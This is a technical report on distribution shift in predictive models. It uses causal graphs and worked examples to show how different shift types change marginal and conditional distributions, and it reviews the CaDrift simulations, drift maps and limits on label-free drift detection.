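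The odds ratio gives a useful test when both marginals are stable. In a two-by-two table, it is the product of one diagonal's cells divided by the product of the other's, and multiplying whole rows and columns leaves it unchanged. For the commuters who drove or took the train, the ratio was $(10\times10)/(40\times40)=1/16$ in spring and 16 in autumn, so no combination of covariate and label shift could have turned one table into the other.

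In tables of any size, a factorizable joint shift also cannot change the joint distribution if $P(X)$ and $P(Y)$ both stay fixed. So if the relation between $X$ and $Y$ changes while the marginals stay fixed, the two most common assumptions about distribution shift, covariate shift and label shift, cannot explain the change, either alone or in combination.

### A changed rule for the outcome

A target-mechanism shift is hardest to see when the outcome is a leaf of the graph, meaning that it has no effects. Barboza and colleagues state as a corollary that $P(Y\mid X)$ then changes and $P(X)$ does not. The proof for $P(X)$ takes one line. If $Y$ causes nothing, its mechanism is the only factor in the joint distribution that contains $Y$, and

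$$\sum_y P(Y=y\mid \mathrm{PA}_Y)=1$$

whatever the mechanism is. The stability of $P(X)$ doesn't depend on any numerical coincidence, and it holds for hidden causes as well as recorded ones.

When the outcome's mechanism $P(Y\mid \mathrm{PA}_Y)$ changes, $P(Y\mid X)$ also changes if the inputs include all the outcome's direct causes, because the two conditionals are then equal. If some causes are hidden, $P(Y\mid X)$ may stay the same. Suppose $Y$ copies a hidden fair coin unrelated to the inputs, and later takes the opposite value. The mechanism has reversed, but $P(Y=1\mid X)$ is still one half.

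Models that forecast a future event generally fit the leaf case, because their inputs exist before the outcome does. The way an outcome is defined or recorded can change even when the patients do not. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* describes how doctors moved from the Sepsis-2 criteria, which relied on signs of inflammation, to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which rely on organ dysfunction. The same patient could then receive a different label. COVID-19 had no diagnostic code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

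If the inputs include effects of the outcome, a target-mechanism shift can change the inputs' joint distribution even when each input's marginal stays the same. Suppose the chain is $X_1\to Y\to X_2$, where $X_1$ is a risk factor, $Y$ a disease and $X_2$ a laboratory test. Half of people have the risk factor. $Y$ equals $X_1$ 80% of the time before the shift and 20% after it, while the test equals $Y$ 90% of the time throughout. The marginal probabilities of $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ all stay at one half, but the rate at which $X_1$ and $X_2$ agree falls from 74% to 26%.

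Accuracy doesn't change in this example. The test is more reliable than the risk factor, so the most accurate rule is to follow the test result, which is right 90% of the time in both periods. But for someone with the risk factor and a positive test, the chance of disease falls from 97% to 69%. Barboza and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a simulation in which target drift barely reduced accuracy.

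### A changed mechanism upstream of the outcome

Suppose doctors prescribe a drug to half their patients. Of those with a prescription, 90% take the drug, and nobody else does. Patients who take it recover 80% of the time and the others 30%. The causal chain is $A\to M\to Y$, from prescription to taking the drug to recovery. Then the price rises, and only 60% of patients with a prescription take the drug.

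Recovery among patients with a prescription was

$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.3=0.75$$

and is now

$$0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3=0.60$$

The price rise causes a concept shift for a model whose only input is the prescription, while $P(X)$ stays the same. If the pharmacy also reports who took the drug, the same price rise causes a covariate shift for a model that uses both inputs, because $P(Y\mid A,M)$ hasn't changed.

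Barboza and colleagues give a proposition for shifts in which the mechanism of $X_i$ changes while all the others, including the outcome's, stay the same.

1. $P(Y\mid \mathrm{PA}_Y)$ does not change. This is simply the assumption that the outcome's mechanism is the same.
2. For a cause $a$ further upstream than $X_i$, $P(Y\mid a)$ may change. It is an average over the values of $X_i$, and the changed mechanism alters how often each value occurs for a given $a$. In the example, $a$ is the prescription and $X_i$ is taking the drug.
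3. If $X_j$ is an effect of $X_i$ and blocks every path between $X_i$ and $Y$, then $P(Y\mid X_j)$ does not change. If it leaves a path open, $P(Y\mid X_j)$ may change.

The shift variable gives a short proof of the third part. Its only arrow leads to $X_i$, so every path from $S$ to $Y$ continues along a path from $X_i$ to $Y$. $X_j$ blocks all of those, so $Y$ is independent of $S$ given $X_j$, which means that $P(Y\mid X_j)$ is the same before and after. (The published proof shows only that $P(Y\mid X_j)$ equals itself within one period. It never compares the two periods.)

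The word "every" in the third part matters because predicting recovery from the drug's blood concentration alone can fail, even if the drug works only through that concentration. Suppose sicker patients are more willing to pay for the drug. Illness then connects taking the drug to recovery by a second path, which the concentration doesn't block. After the price rise, a high concentration indicates a sicker patient than it used to, so $P(Y\mid \text{concentration})$ changes.

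Barboza and colleagues' summary table lists endogenous drift as a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. This is too coarse, because a changed mechanism upstream of the outcome is a covariate shift when the data are complete.

### A shift in a common cause

In a confounder shift, $P(C)$ changes for some common cause $C$ of an input and the outcome. If $C$ is an input and the data include the outcome's other direct causes, this is another covariate shift. If $C$ is hidden, the shift is harder to analyze because it may not be a covariate shift.

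In an example from Barboza and colleagues, $X$ is a treatment, $Y$ is recovery and $C$ is the severity of the disease. Severe patients are more likely to receive the treatment and less likely to recover. Suppose 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild patients receive the treatment. Severe patients recover 60% of the time with treatment and 30% without it, while mild patients recover 90% of the time with treatment and 80% without it. The share of severe cases then falls from a half to a fifth.

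| Recovery rate | Half of cases severe | One fifth severe |
|---|---|---|
| Among patients who received treatment, $P(Y\mid X=1)$ | 66% | 75% |
| Among patients who did not, $P(Y\mid X=0)$ | 70% | 77% |
| If everyone received it, $P(Y\mid do(X=1))$ | 75% | 84% |
| If nobody did, $P(Y\mid do(X=0))$ | 55% | 70% |
| Severe patients, with and without, $P(Y\mid do(X),C)$ | 60%, 30% | 60%, 30% |
| Mild patients, with and without, $P(Y\mid do(X),C)$ | 90%, 80% | 90%, 80% |

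The second proposition of Barboza and colleagues explains the pattern. It says that when only $P(C)$ changes, $P(Y\mid X)$ may change but $P(Y\mid do(X),C)$ cannot. With $Z$ standing for the outcome's other direct causes, the ordinary conditional distribution is

$$P(Y\mid X)=\mathbb{E}_{C,Z\mid X}\big[P(Y\mid \mathrm{PA}_Y)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the values that $C$ and $Z$ take among cases with the given $X$. The brackets contain the outcome's mechanism, which hasn't changed, but the weights in the average depend on $P(C)$ through Bayes' rule. In the table, severe cases fall from 80% of treated patients to 50%.

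For the interventional distribution, an experimenter sets $X$ and looks only at patients with $C=c$:

$$P(Y\mid do(X),c)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\mid do(X),c}\big[P(Y\mid \mathrm{PA}_Y)\big]$$

$C$ has no causes in the graph, so $P(C)$ is a separate factor of the joint distribution and drops out when we condition on $C$. Setting $X$ replaces only the mechanism of $X$. The term in brackets and the weights on $Z$ therefore depend only on mechanisms that stayed the same.

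Averaging over patients brings $P(C)$ back:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_c P(Y\mid do(X),c)\,P(c)$$

The recovery rates with and without treatment change because the mix of patients has changed, even though the treatment works as it always did in each severity group. Barboza and colleagues add that the average treatment effect changes too. Here it falls from 20 percentage points to 14, but only because severe patients benefit more than mild ones. If the treatment added 20 points in both groups, its average effect would stay at 20 while both recovery rates rose.

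A shift in a hidden confounder usually changes $P(X)$ as well as $P(Y\mid X)$. In the example, the share of patients who receive treatment falls from 50% to 32%. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024), which studies how to adapt models to such shifts, treats a simultaneous change in both distributions as the typical result of unobserved confounding.

But $P(X)$ need not change. Let $C$ take three values, with $X$ and $Y$ independent of each other given $C$, and

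$$P(X{=}1\mid C)=P(Y{=}1\mid C)=0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.8$$

for the low, middle and high value. $P(C)$ goes from (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). The low and high groups are the same size in both periods, so $P(X=1)$ and $P(Y=1)$ are both one half before and after. $X$ and $Y$ agree with probability $0.2^2+0.8^2=0.68$ in the outer groups and 0.5 in the middle one. A model that predicts $Y$ by copying $X$ is therefore right with probability

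$$0.9\times0.68+0.1\times0.5=0.662$$

before the shift and

$$0.1\times0.68+0.9\times0.5=0.518$$

after it. Accuracy falls from 66.2% to 51.8%, close to guessing, while no mechanism but $P(C)$ has changed.

In this example, $P(X)$ depends only on the average of the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, weighted by $P(C)$, whereas the association between $X$ and $Y$ depends on how widely those probabilities vary across the population. The shift kept the average and removed most of the variation. This would be impossible if the hidden cause $C$ had only two values, because fixing the weighted average of two different numbers also fixes their weights. If $C$ has more possible values than $X$, some change in $P(C)$ always leaves $P(X)$ unchanged.

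This kind of shift is easier to detect when the model has more inputs. If the model had a second input with the same relation to $C$, the two inputs would agree in 66.2% of cases before the shift and 51.8% after. Each input's marginal would still be one half, but the change in their joint distribution would make the shift detectable without labels.

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, study the case where $C$ is a hidden subgroup that affects all the observed data. Neither $P(Y\mid X)$ nor $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed, so corrections for covariate shift and label shift both fail. They show that the best predictor for the new population can still be recovered if the training data contain certain additional variables, unlabelled data are available from the new population, and the inputs reveal enough about the subgroup. In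 the three-valued example with one input, unlabelled data from the two periods are indistinguishable, so they can't be used to adapt the predictor.

### An arrow that appears or disappears

Structural shift can leave marginals fixed even when the groups are unbalanced. For example, suppose an input $X_j$ is an effect of $Y$ and has no effects itself. The shift removes the arrow from $Y$ to $X_j$, and the values of $X_j$ are instead drawn at random from its old marginal. $P(X_j)$ is then unchanged by construction, whatever the class sizes, and $P(Y)$ is unchanged because nothing upstream of $Y$ has changed. But $P(Y\mid X_j)$ is now equal to $P(Y)$.

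A database error could change the conditional distribution without changing the marginals. If a faulty merge randomly assigned each patient's test result to another patient, the histogram of test results would stay exactly the same, but the results would be useless for diagnosing the patients they were attached to.

Shuffling an input usually changes the joint distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, because the shuffled input also loses its relation to the other inputs. If the merge shuffled the codes in example A, symptom and code would agree in 50% of cases instead of 70%. If the shuffled variable is the only input, or was unrelated to the others, $P(X)$ stays fixed too.

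A structural shift changes the marginal and conditional distributions in the same way as a changed mechanism at the variable that gained or lost a cause. For example, when a tax that buyers used to ignore begins to affect demand, the outcome gains a cause. If the data already include the tax, $P(X)$ stays fixed and $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, exactly as in a target-mechanism shift with a leaf outcome. Removing an arrow between two inputs upstream of the outcome instead produces a covariate shift.

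### How omitted variables turn an input shift into a concept shift

The commuter table at the start of this report looked like a target-mechanism shift because the effect of driving on lateness reversed. We can add a variable $R$ for which route was under repair, which was always the railway in spring and always the motorway in autumn. $P(Y\mid X,R)$, the rate of lateness for each mode of travel given which route was under repair, stayed the same all year. Only the distribution of $R$ changed, so the event is a pure covariate shift when $R$ is among the inputs.

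Algebraically, the relation that a model without $R$ learns is an average:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_r P(Y\mid X,r)\,P(r\mid X)$$

A change in the weights $P(r\mid X)$ changes $P(Y\mid X)$ even if $P(Y\mid X,r)$ stays fixed. Whether a shift counts as a changed mechanism therefore depends partly on which variables the analyst includes in the graph. If $R$ had been recorded, a single histogram would have made the shift obvious, but this would not have fixed the model, because the spring data contained no day with the motorway under repair.

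An omitted cause can change $P(Y\mid X)$ even if it is unrelated to the inputs, as the repairs are unrelated to who drives. The criterion of Subbaswamy and colleagues can miss this change. It counts $P(Y\mid Z)$, for a chosen set of inputs $Z$, as stable if the outcome's mechanism is stable and no open path from $Z$ to $Y$ contains an edge that can change. Suppose the repairs $R$ are recorded but the model uses only the mode of travel $X$. No path from $X$ to lateness $Y$ passes through $R$, so the criterion would count $P(Y\mid X)$ as stable. Checking for open paths from the shift variable $S$ to $Y$ avoids this error, because the path $S\to R\to Y$ is open.

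Measurement errors have the same effect. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* describes a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the input distribution is visibly different. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new hospital's, barely helps. The hospitals turn out to use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient.

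If the second hospital's monitors read five units too high, a reading of 100 there corresponds to a reading of 95 in training. The patient's true state has the same relation to sepsis at both hospitals, but the monitor reading does not. Importance weighting corrects for the change in $P(X)$ but not for the change in $P(Y\mid X)$, so the right remedy is to recalibrate the monitors.

The way patients enter a dataset can also change the observed $P(Y\mid X)$. A model trained on hospital admissions may be miscalibrated in a general practice, because hospital patients are usually sicker and another doctor has often already referred them. If admission depended only on the inputs, $P(Y\mid X)$ would be the same in both places. If it depended only on the outcome, it would produce a label shift. If admission depends on both in a way that doesn't factor into $h(x)\,g(y)$, it can change $P(Y\mid X)$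 in almost any direction.

*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic shifts from observed shifts. An intrinsic shift is a change in a variable's distribution given all its true causes, including hidden ones. An observed shift is a change in its distribution given only its recorded causes, among the cases that entered the dataset. The commuters' lateness had an observed shift but no intrinsic shift with $R$ in the graph.

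The paper adds that an intrinsic shift generally implies an observed shift. The hidden coin example is an exception, because when the outcome switched sides of the coin, there was an intrinsic shift but no observed shift.

### Cancellation and faithfulness

Several of these examples rely on changes that exactly cancel, which faithfulness assumptions exclude. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024) assumes "shift faithfulness", meaning that whenever the mechanism of a common cause changes between two environments, the observed mechanism of each of its effects also changes. It uses this assumption to look for hidden confounding by checking whether the averages of two variables move together across environments.

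The three-valued example violates the assumption. $P(C)$ changes drastically, but the averages of $X$ and $Y$ are one half in both periods, so the method would not detect a common cause.

Near-cancellation can hide a shift almost as well as exact cancellation, as it did when 51% of the commuters drove, and it is much more common. The usual defence of faithfulness addresses only exact cancellation, which requires a precise numerical balance. That balance would have probability zero if the model's probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous range.

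In the three-valued example, suppose $P(C)$ changed to (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) instead. $P(X=1)$ would fall from 50% to 48.5%, and a standard comparison would need about 17,000 cases per period to detect this with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. Accuracy would fall from 66.2% to 52.7%, and detecting that would take about 200 labelled cases per period.

Cancellation can also be deliberate. A data pipeline that rescales every input to the same mean and variance each month keeps those two statistics constant however the patients change. A clinic that fills a fixed quota for each age group likewise keeps its age distribution constant. Faithfulness is therefore a poor assumption for any quantity that someone is holding constant.

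Changes that cancel in the marginal by the end of a shift may not cancel during it. Barboza and colleagues distinguish gradual drift, in which each new case comes from either the old model or the new one, from incremental drift, in which the model itself changes step by step. In gradual drift, the data are a mixture of the two distributions, so a marginal that is the same at both ends stays the same throughout. In incremental drift, it can change along the way. If the low group in the three-valued example shrank first, $P(C)$ might pass through (0.05, 0.50, 0.45), and $P(X=1)$ would rise to 62% before returning to 50%. Monitoring during the transition could therefore detect a change that comparing the two ends would miss.

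### The footprints side by side

In the table below, "always" means that the distribution changes in every shift of that type, and "never" means that it cannot change. "Usually" means that it generally changes but can stay the same because effects cancel or in other special cases. The data include all direct causes of the outcome unless the row mentions a hidden variable, and $do(X)$ sets all the inputs.

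| Type of shift | $P(X_j)$ | $P(X)$ | $P(Y)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ | $P(Y\mid$ direct causes$)$ | $P(Y\mid do(X))$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, including a changed mechanism or common cause among the inputs | usually | always | usually | never | never | never |
| Label shift, outcome causes the inputs | usually | usually | always | usually | always | always |
| Conditional shift, outcome causes the inputs | usually | usually | never | usually | never | never |
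| Target-mechanism shift, outcome is a leaf | never | never | usually | always | always | always |
| Target-mechanism shift, effects of the outcome among the inputs | usually | usually | usually | usually | always | always |
| Changed mechanism at a hidden step between inputs and outcome | never | never | usually | usually | never | usually |
| Confounder shift, common cause hidden | usually | usually | usually | usually | never | usually |
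| Structural shift, arrow from outcome to an input cut and the input redrawn | never | usually | never | usually | never | never |

In label shift, the outcome has no causes in the graph, so its distribution given its direct causes is $P(Y)$. Setting the inputs doesn't affect the outcome, which is why the last entry in that row is also "always".

An analyst who has only inputs and outcomes can estimate the columns up to $P(Y\mid X)$. The remaining columns require a record of the direct causes, an experiment, or strong assumptions about the graph. Without any of these, a hidden confounder shift looks the same as a target-mechanism shift when some inputs are effects of the outcome, because every visible distribution may change in both. The structural shift in the table is a special case of a conditional shift, and an analyst cannot tell from the data whether an arrow was removed or the relation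 weakened to zero. Label shift is easier to recognise because $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed, which labelled data can confirm.

When $P(X)$ stays fixed and $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, the change may be in the outcome's own mechanism, in a hidden step before it, or in a hidden common cause whose effects on $P(X)$ cancel. In the prescription example, the price rise cut recovery among patients with a prescription from 75% to 60%. Drug resistance that lowered recovery among those who took the drug from 80% to 63% would have produced the same joint distribution of prescriptions and recoveries. A record of who took the drug would help separate the two explanations, but a larger sample would not.

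## What simulated shifts show

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses which mechanism changes, so the cause of each resulting change in the data is known. Barboza and colleagues tested their classification of shifts with CaDrift, a program they wrote to generate data streams from structural causal models, changing one kind of mechanism at a time.

### How the experiments worked

The simulations use three hand-built causal graphs. The first has six variables besides the outcome, and the other two have ten. One variable in the first graph and one in the third are hidden from the model. The outcome affects no other variable in the first two graphs. In the third, it affects the inputs $X_7$ and $X_8$, which both affect $X_9$.

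Each variable other than the outcome is a function of its causes plus random noise. The functions were linear in one set of runs and polynomial or S-shaped in another. CaDrift scatters 50 points, called prototypes, among the values the outcome's direct causes can take, and assigns each prototype one of the five outcome classes. Every new case gets the class of its nearest prototype.

A target-mechanism shift moves the prototypes, and an endogenous shift changes the equation of another variable. Exogenous and confounder shifts change the distribution of a variable that has no causes.

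Each stream had 20,000 cases, with a shift every 2,000. CaDrift restored the original model before each new shift, so all nine shifts in a stream started from the same model. The results are averages over ten datasets for each graph and type of shift.

To measure changes in the inputs, the researchers computed the MMD between the original inputs and those in sliding windows of 200 cases. They call this marginal divergence, but it compares the joint distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, not each input separately.

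To measure changes in $P(Y\mid X)$, they fitted a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs class probabilities, to each window. They compared its probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $q$ from a regression fitted to the original data, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

They averaged this over a fixed set of inputs $x$.

They also tracked the accuracy of a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. Each leaf keeps counts of the cases that reach it. It splits on the input that best separates the classes once that input's lead over the second-best exceeds

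$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{R^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases at the leaf, $R$ is the range of the score and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. The basic tree never undoes a split. After a shift, it can only update the counts in its leaves and add more splits below them. The tree predicted each case before learning from it, and the labels arrived either immediately or 100 cases late.

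### Results by type of shift

The paper summarises the results as follows:

| Type of shift | MMD of the inputs | Conditional divergence | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | rises | rises | low to moderate |
| Endogenous | rises | rises | moderate to high |
| Confounder | rises | rises | moderate |
| Target-mechanism | no change | rises | moderate to high |
| Structural | variable | variable | variable |

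The table gives the direction of each change and describes its size in words, without effect sizes. The exogenous, endogenous and confounder rows differ only in how they describe the loss of accuracy, although Barboza and colleagues conclude that each type of shift has its own signature. Among the types with a consistent pattern, only target-mechanism shift differs from the rest in the two divergences.

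The results also depended on the graph. Exogenous shifts lowered accuracy in the second graph but mostly not in the others, apart from small fluctuations when labels were late. Endogenous shifts lowered accuracy, which then recovered. Confounder shifts lowered accuracy more when the equations were nonlinear. Target-mechanism shifts lowered accuracy in the first two graphs but had little effect in the third. Some structural shifts noticeably lowered accuracy while both divergences stayed low.

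The researchers also paired the tree with DDM, a detector that responds to rising error. This combination gave mixed results after endogenous shifts and no apparent benefit when the equations were nonlinear. The researchers suggest that discarding the old model helps when the new data contradict it, but loses useful information when the data have only moved to an unfamiliar region.

A shift can make prediction easier. When single equations in the second graph changed slightly with each case, accuracy sometimes rose to nearly 100%, because the outcome's causes had moved into a region where one class dominated.

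### Why the conditional divergence rose when $P(Y\mid X)$ had not changed

Every exogenous shift in these experiments changed an observed input that had no causes. These were covariate shifts, so $P(Y\mid X)$ stayed the same. The conditional divergence rose anyway because a refitted linear model depends on where the data lie as well as on $P(Y\mid X)$.

Suppose a single input takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the probability that $Y=1$ is 20%, 80% and 20%, respectively. At first, half the cases are at 0 and half at 1, and a logistic regression fits them perfectly with a rising curve. Then the inputs shift, so that half the cases are at 1 and half at 2. The refitted curve falls, and it gives a 98% probability of $Y=1$ at 0, where the true probability is still 20%. Averaged over the original inputs, the KL divergence between the two regressions is about 0.75, although the true divergence is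 zero.

CaDrift's outcome has the same property, since its 50 prototypes produce class boundaries that no linear model can fit. Each window also has only 200 cases, from which the regression estimates 55 coefficients for ten inputs and five classes, so some divergence would appear even without a shift.

The problem affects more than the exogenous shifts. The paper lists the variables changed in each of the 27 shifts of each type, nine per graph. Applying d-separation to its printed equations shows how many of those shifts can change $P(Y\mid X)$ for a model that uses all the observed inputs:

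| Type of shift | Shifts | Shifts that can change $P(Y\mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | 27 | 0 |
| Endogenous | 27 | 6 |
| Confounder | 27 | 10 |

The rest are covariate shifts. In the second graph, the outcome is an exact function of observed inputs, so a single rule would have been 100% accurate through all the exogenous, endogenous and confounder shifts. The tree lost accuracy there because it had learned only an approximation of that rule, which was less accurate in the new regions.

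Under a confounder shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed if only observed variables change, but it can change if a hidden common cause does. Of the 27 confounder shifts, 17 changed only observed variables and ten changed a hidden common cause. This helps resolve an apparent contradiction between the paper's proposition that $P(Y\mid X)$ may change under a confounder shift and its later remark that accuracy can fall without such a change, through shifts in spurious associations. The remark is correct for the 17 shifts in which only observed variables changed.

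Some of the 17 are not confounder shifts, because in the printed equations $X_9$ and $X_{10}$ in the second graph affect only the outcome, and $X_1$ in the first graph affects the outcome only through $X_3$. The equations for the second graph also make $X_4$ and $X_6$ depend on each other, which a graph without cycles does not allow. This may be a misprint.

### Effects of the outcome can mask a changed mechanism

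In the third graph, target-mechanism shifts barely reduced accuracy when the equations were linear and reduced it only somewhat when they were nonlinear. Barboza and colleagues attribute this to $X_7$, $X_8$ and $X_9$, which act as noisy copies of the outcome. A Hoeffding tree splits first on the inputs that best separate the classes, so it probably relied on these three. Moving the prototypes changes how the outcome depends on its causes but not how $X_7$ and $X_8$ depend on the outcome.

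One of the structural shifts supports this explanation. From case 8,000 to case 10,000, CaDrift removed the arrow from the outcome to $X_7$. Accuracy fell sharply with both linear and nonlinear equations, even though the outcome's own mechanism had not changed. A more direct test would repeat the target-mechanism shifts without giving the tree $X_7$, $X_8$ and $X_9$.

The earlier chain of risk factor, disease and laboratory test shows the same asymmetry. Reversing the effect of the risk factor left accuracy unchanged. If the test results became random, the accuracy of a model that relied on the test would fall from 90% to 50%, even though the risk factor would still predict the disease 80% of the time. A monitor that tracks only accuracy can miss a change in how a disease arises but raise an alarm when a laboratory changes its equipment.

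The paper reports that the MMD shows no change in the inputs under target-mechanism shift, and explains that only the outcome's mechanism changed. This explanation works for the first two graphs, where the outcome is a leaf. It may not hold for the third, where the outcome affects some of the inputs and the shift can spread to them, according to the paper's own corollary.

The MMD may have missed the change. In the chain example, reversing the risk factor's effect changes how often the risk factor and the test agree. With a Gaussian kernel whose width matches the typical distance between cases, the squared MMD for these two inputs is about 0.036. Adding seven unrelated yes-or-no inputs, to match the nine in the third graph, reduces it to about 0.002. For two windows of 200 cases from the same distribution, the simplest estimator of squared MMD would average about 0.004. A flat MMD curve is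 therefore weak evidence that $P(X)$ stayed the same.

### Shifts that happen together

A heatwave could coincide with a new electricity tariff, so that the weather and people's response to it change together. Barboza and colleagues combined target-mechanism shift with each of the other four types, and endogenous shift with exogenous and confounder shift.

Adding a target-mechanism shift left the MMD pattern the same as under the other shift alone, but it raised the conditional divergence and generally lowered accuracy further. Accuracy now fluctuated visibly under structural shifts that had previously left it unchanged. The third graph was again the exception, and its accuracy was nearly perfect unless the arrow from the outcome to $X_7$ disappeared.

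The researchers conclude that the signatures of individual shifts may persist when shifts are combined, but that the causes are then harder to separate. The results for target-mechanism shift are less encouraging than this suggests. An exogenous shift raises both the MMD and the conditional divergence, with or without a target-mechanism shift. Accuracy falls further when both shifts are present, but this distinguishes the two cases only if the analyst knows how much accuracy would have fallen under the exogenous shift alone.

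### Older stream generators

Older generators change the labelling rule or move clusters of data without using a causal graph. SEA, which Street and Kim published in 2001, draws three inputs uniformly between 0 and 10 and assigns the class by whether the first two sum to more than a threshold. A shift moves the threshold and leaves $P(X)$ unchanged. Moving it from 8 to 9 changes the class of 8.5% of cases. Sine works similarly with a curved boundary, while RandomRBF moves the centres of clusters, which also changes $P(X)$.

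Another common technique is to join two streams. To produce gradual drift, scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.data.ConceptDriftStream* draws each case from either an old or a new stream, and the probability of choosing the new one rises along an S-shaped curve.

In 2015, Webb and colleagues called for generators that produce a wider range of shifts. In their earlier paper on the CaDrift generator, *CADRIFT*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) compared it with SEA, Sine and RandomRBF. The MMD, computed on inputs and outcome together, generally stayed below 0.1 for the older generators but reached about 0.2 for Sine. CaDrift's streams varied more and looked closer to real electricity and weather data. Successive cases were also correlated in CaDrift's streams and the real data, but not in SEA's or Sine's streams.

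The older generators are still useful for studying hidden changes, despite their low MMD values. SEA and Sine keep the input distribution fixed by construction, so any change in the joint distribution comes from the labels. Such a change can still greatly reduce accuracy. On Sine, a plain Hoeffding tree averaged 52.9% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for the best adaptive method. CaDrift is more useful for studying how a change spreads through other variables, or what happens when some of them are hidden.

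### Measuring drift in real streams

With real data, nobody knows for certain which mechanism changed, but an analyst can measure which distributions did. Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, proposed "drift maps", which show the size of the change for single variables, for combinations of variables and for conditional distributions. Their measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For $P(Y\mid X)$, they average this distance over the values of the inputs:

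$$\sum_x \frac{P_t(x)+P_u(x)}{2}\cdot\frac12\sum_y\big|P_t(y\mid x)-P_u(y\mid x)\big|$$

Here $t$ and $u$ are the two periods. They sort each numerical variable into five bins and estimate the probabilities by counting.

One example compares satellite images of French farmland from May and November 2013. The class is the type of land use, and the inputs are seven bands of light and three indices calculated from them. The distance between the two months was 0.68 for $P(X)$, 0.76 for $P(X\mid Y)$ and 0.48 for $P(Y\mid X)$. It was 0 for $P(Y)$ because each piece of land kept the same label all year. This pattern indicates a conditional shift. For example, a field of winter wheat is green in May and bare in November, but is labelled wheat in both months.

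The vegetation and water indices each changed relatively little on their own but a lot in combination with most other inputs. Similarly, $P(Y\mid X_j)$ changed little for any single input, but the distribution of $Y$ given a pair of inputs changed by up to 0.34. A monitor with one histogram per input would have understated both changes.

$P(X)$ can change while $P(Y)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ both stay the same. This happened in the earlier example, when equal numbers of drivers and train passengers switched to bicycles. Webb and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that $P(Y\mid X)$ must change whenever $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y)$ does not.

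The measured value of 0.48 for $P(Y\mid X)$ is also hard to interpret, because ten inputs with five bins each have almost ten million combinations. If two classes were always equally likely, but each combination occurred only once per period, the estimate would average 0.5. With ten cases per combination and period, it would still average 0.18. Each pair of inputs has only 25 combinations, so estimates for pairs are much more reliable. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that this noise accumulates as inputs are added, and they prove that the distance between joint distributions never shrinks as inputs are added. *Computing Marginal and Conditional Divergences between Decomposable Models with Applications* (2023) instead uses decomposable models, which break a joint distribution into smaller parts.

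The shift observed also depends on which time periods are compared. In data on airline flights, the inputs changed a lot between weekdays and weekends but hardly at all between the first two weeks. The share of flights arriving on time did not follow this weekly cycle and changed most between the second and third weeks.

In Australian electricity data, the map shows a sudden change on 2 May 1997, when trading between states began. Three of the five inputs had been constant until then. The other two, price and demand in New South Wales, continued to vary much as before, and the share of price rises and falls changed little.

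Barboza and colleagues built a generator from a real stream, the same electricity data. They estimated a causal graph from the first half of the data, fitted a small neural network to each mechanism, and used the generated cases as extra training data. When labels arrived 100 cases late, adding 100 generated cases raised one adaptive model's accuracy over the next 100 real cases from 71.8% to 80.8%, but adding 10,000 lowered it to 61.0%. They suggest that the larger sample kept the model fitted to an outdated relation. This is plausible because about three quarters of the data used to fit the generator came from before the new market opened.

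## What can be detected without labels

Outcomes often arrive long after a model makes its predictions. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. Until outcomes arrive, a monitor has only the inputs and whatever the model computes from them.

### The limit when the input distribution stays fixed

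Let $D$ be all the inputs a monitor receives in some period, and let $T(D)$ be any statistic it computes from them. The monitor raises an alarm when $T(D)$ exceeds a threshold $c$. If $D$ has the same distribution before and after a change, then so does $T(D)$, and

$$P_{\text{after}}\big(T(D)>c\big)=P_{\text{before}}\big(T(D)>c\big).$$

The left side is the monitor's power and the right side is its false-alarm rate. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore detects the change 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

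Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, a single-author preprint on stock-ranking models, covers the case where the distribution of $D$ changes a little. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions of $D$. It equals the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. An alarm is an event, so its probability can rise by at most $\delta$. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of its power and its chance of staying silent when nothing has changed, so

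$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac12(1+\delta).$$

In example A, where new software reverses the meaning of a diagnostic code, the symptom $S$ and the code $Z$ disagree for 30% of patients before the reversal and 70% after, so $\delta$ is 0.4 for a single patient. A monitor that raises an alarm when $S$ and $Z$ disagree has a balanced accuracy of 70%, which equals the bound. If $S$ matched the disease only 55% of the time, the best balanced accuracy would be 54% with one patient and about 87% with 200. If $S$ were pure noise, $\delta$ would be zero for any number of patients.

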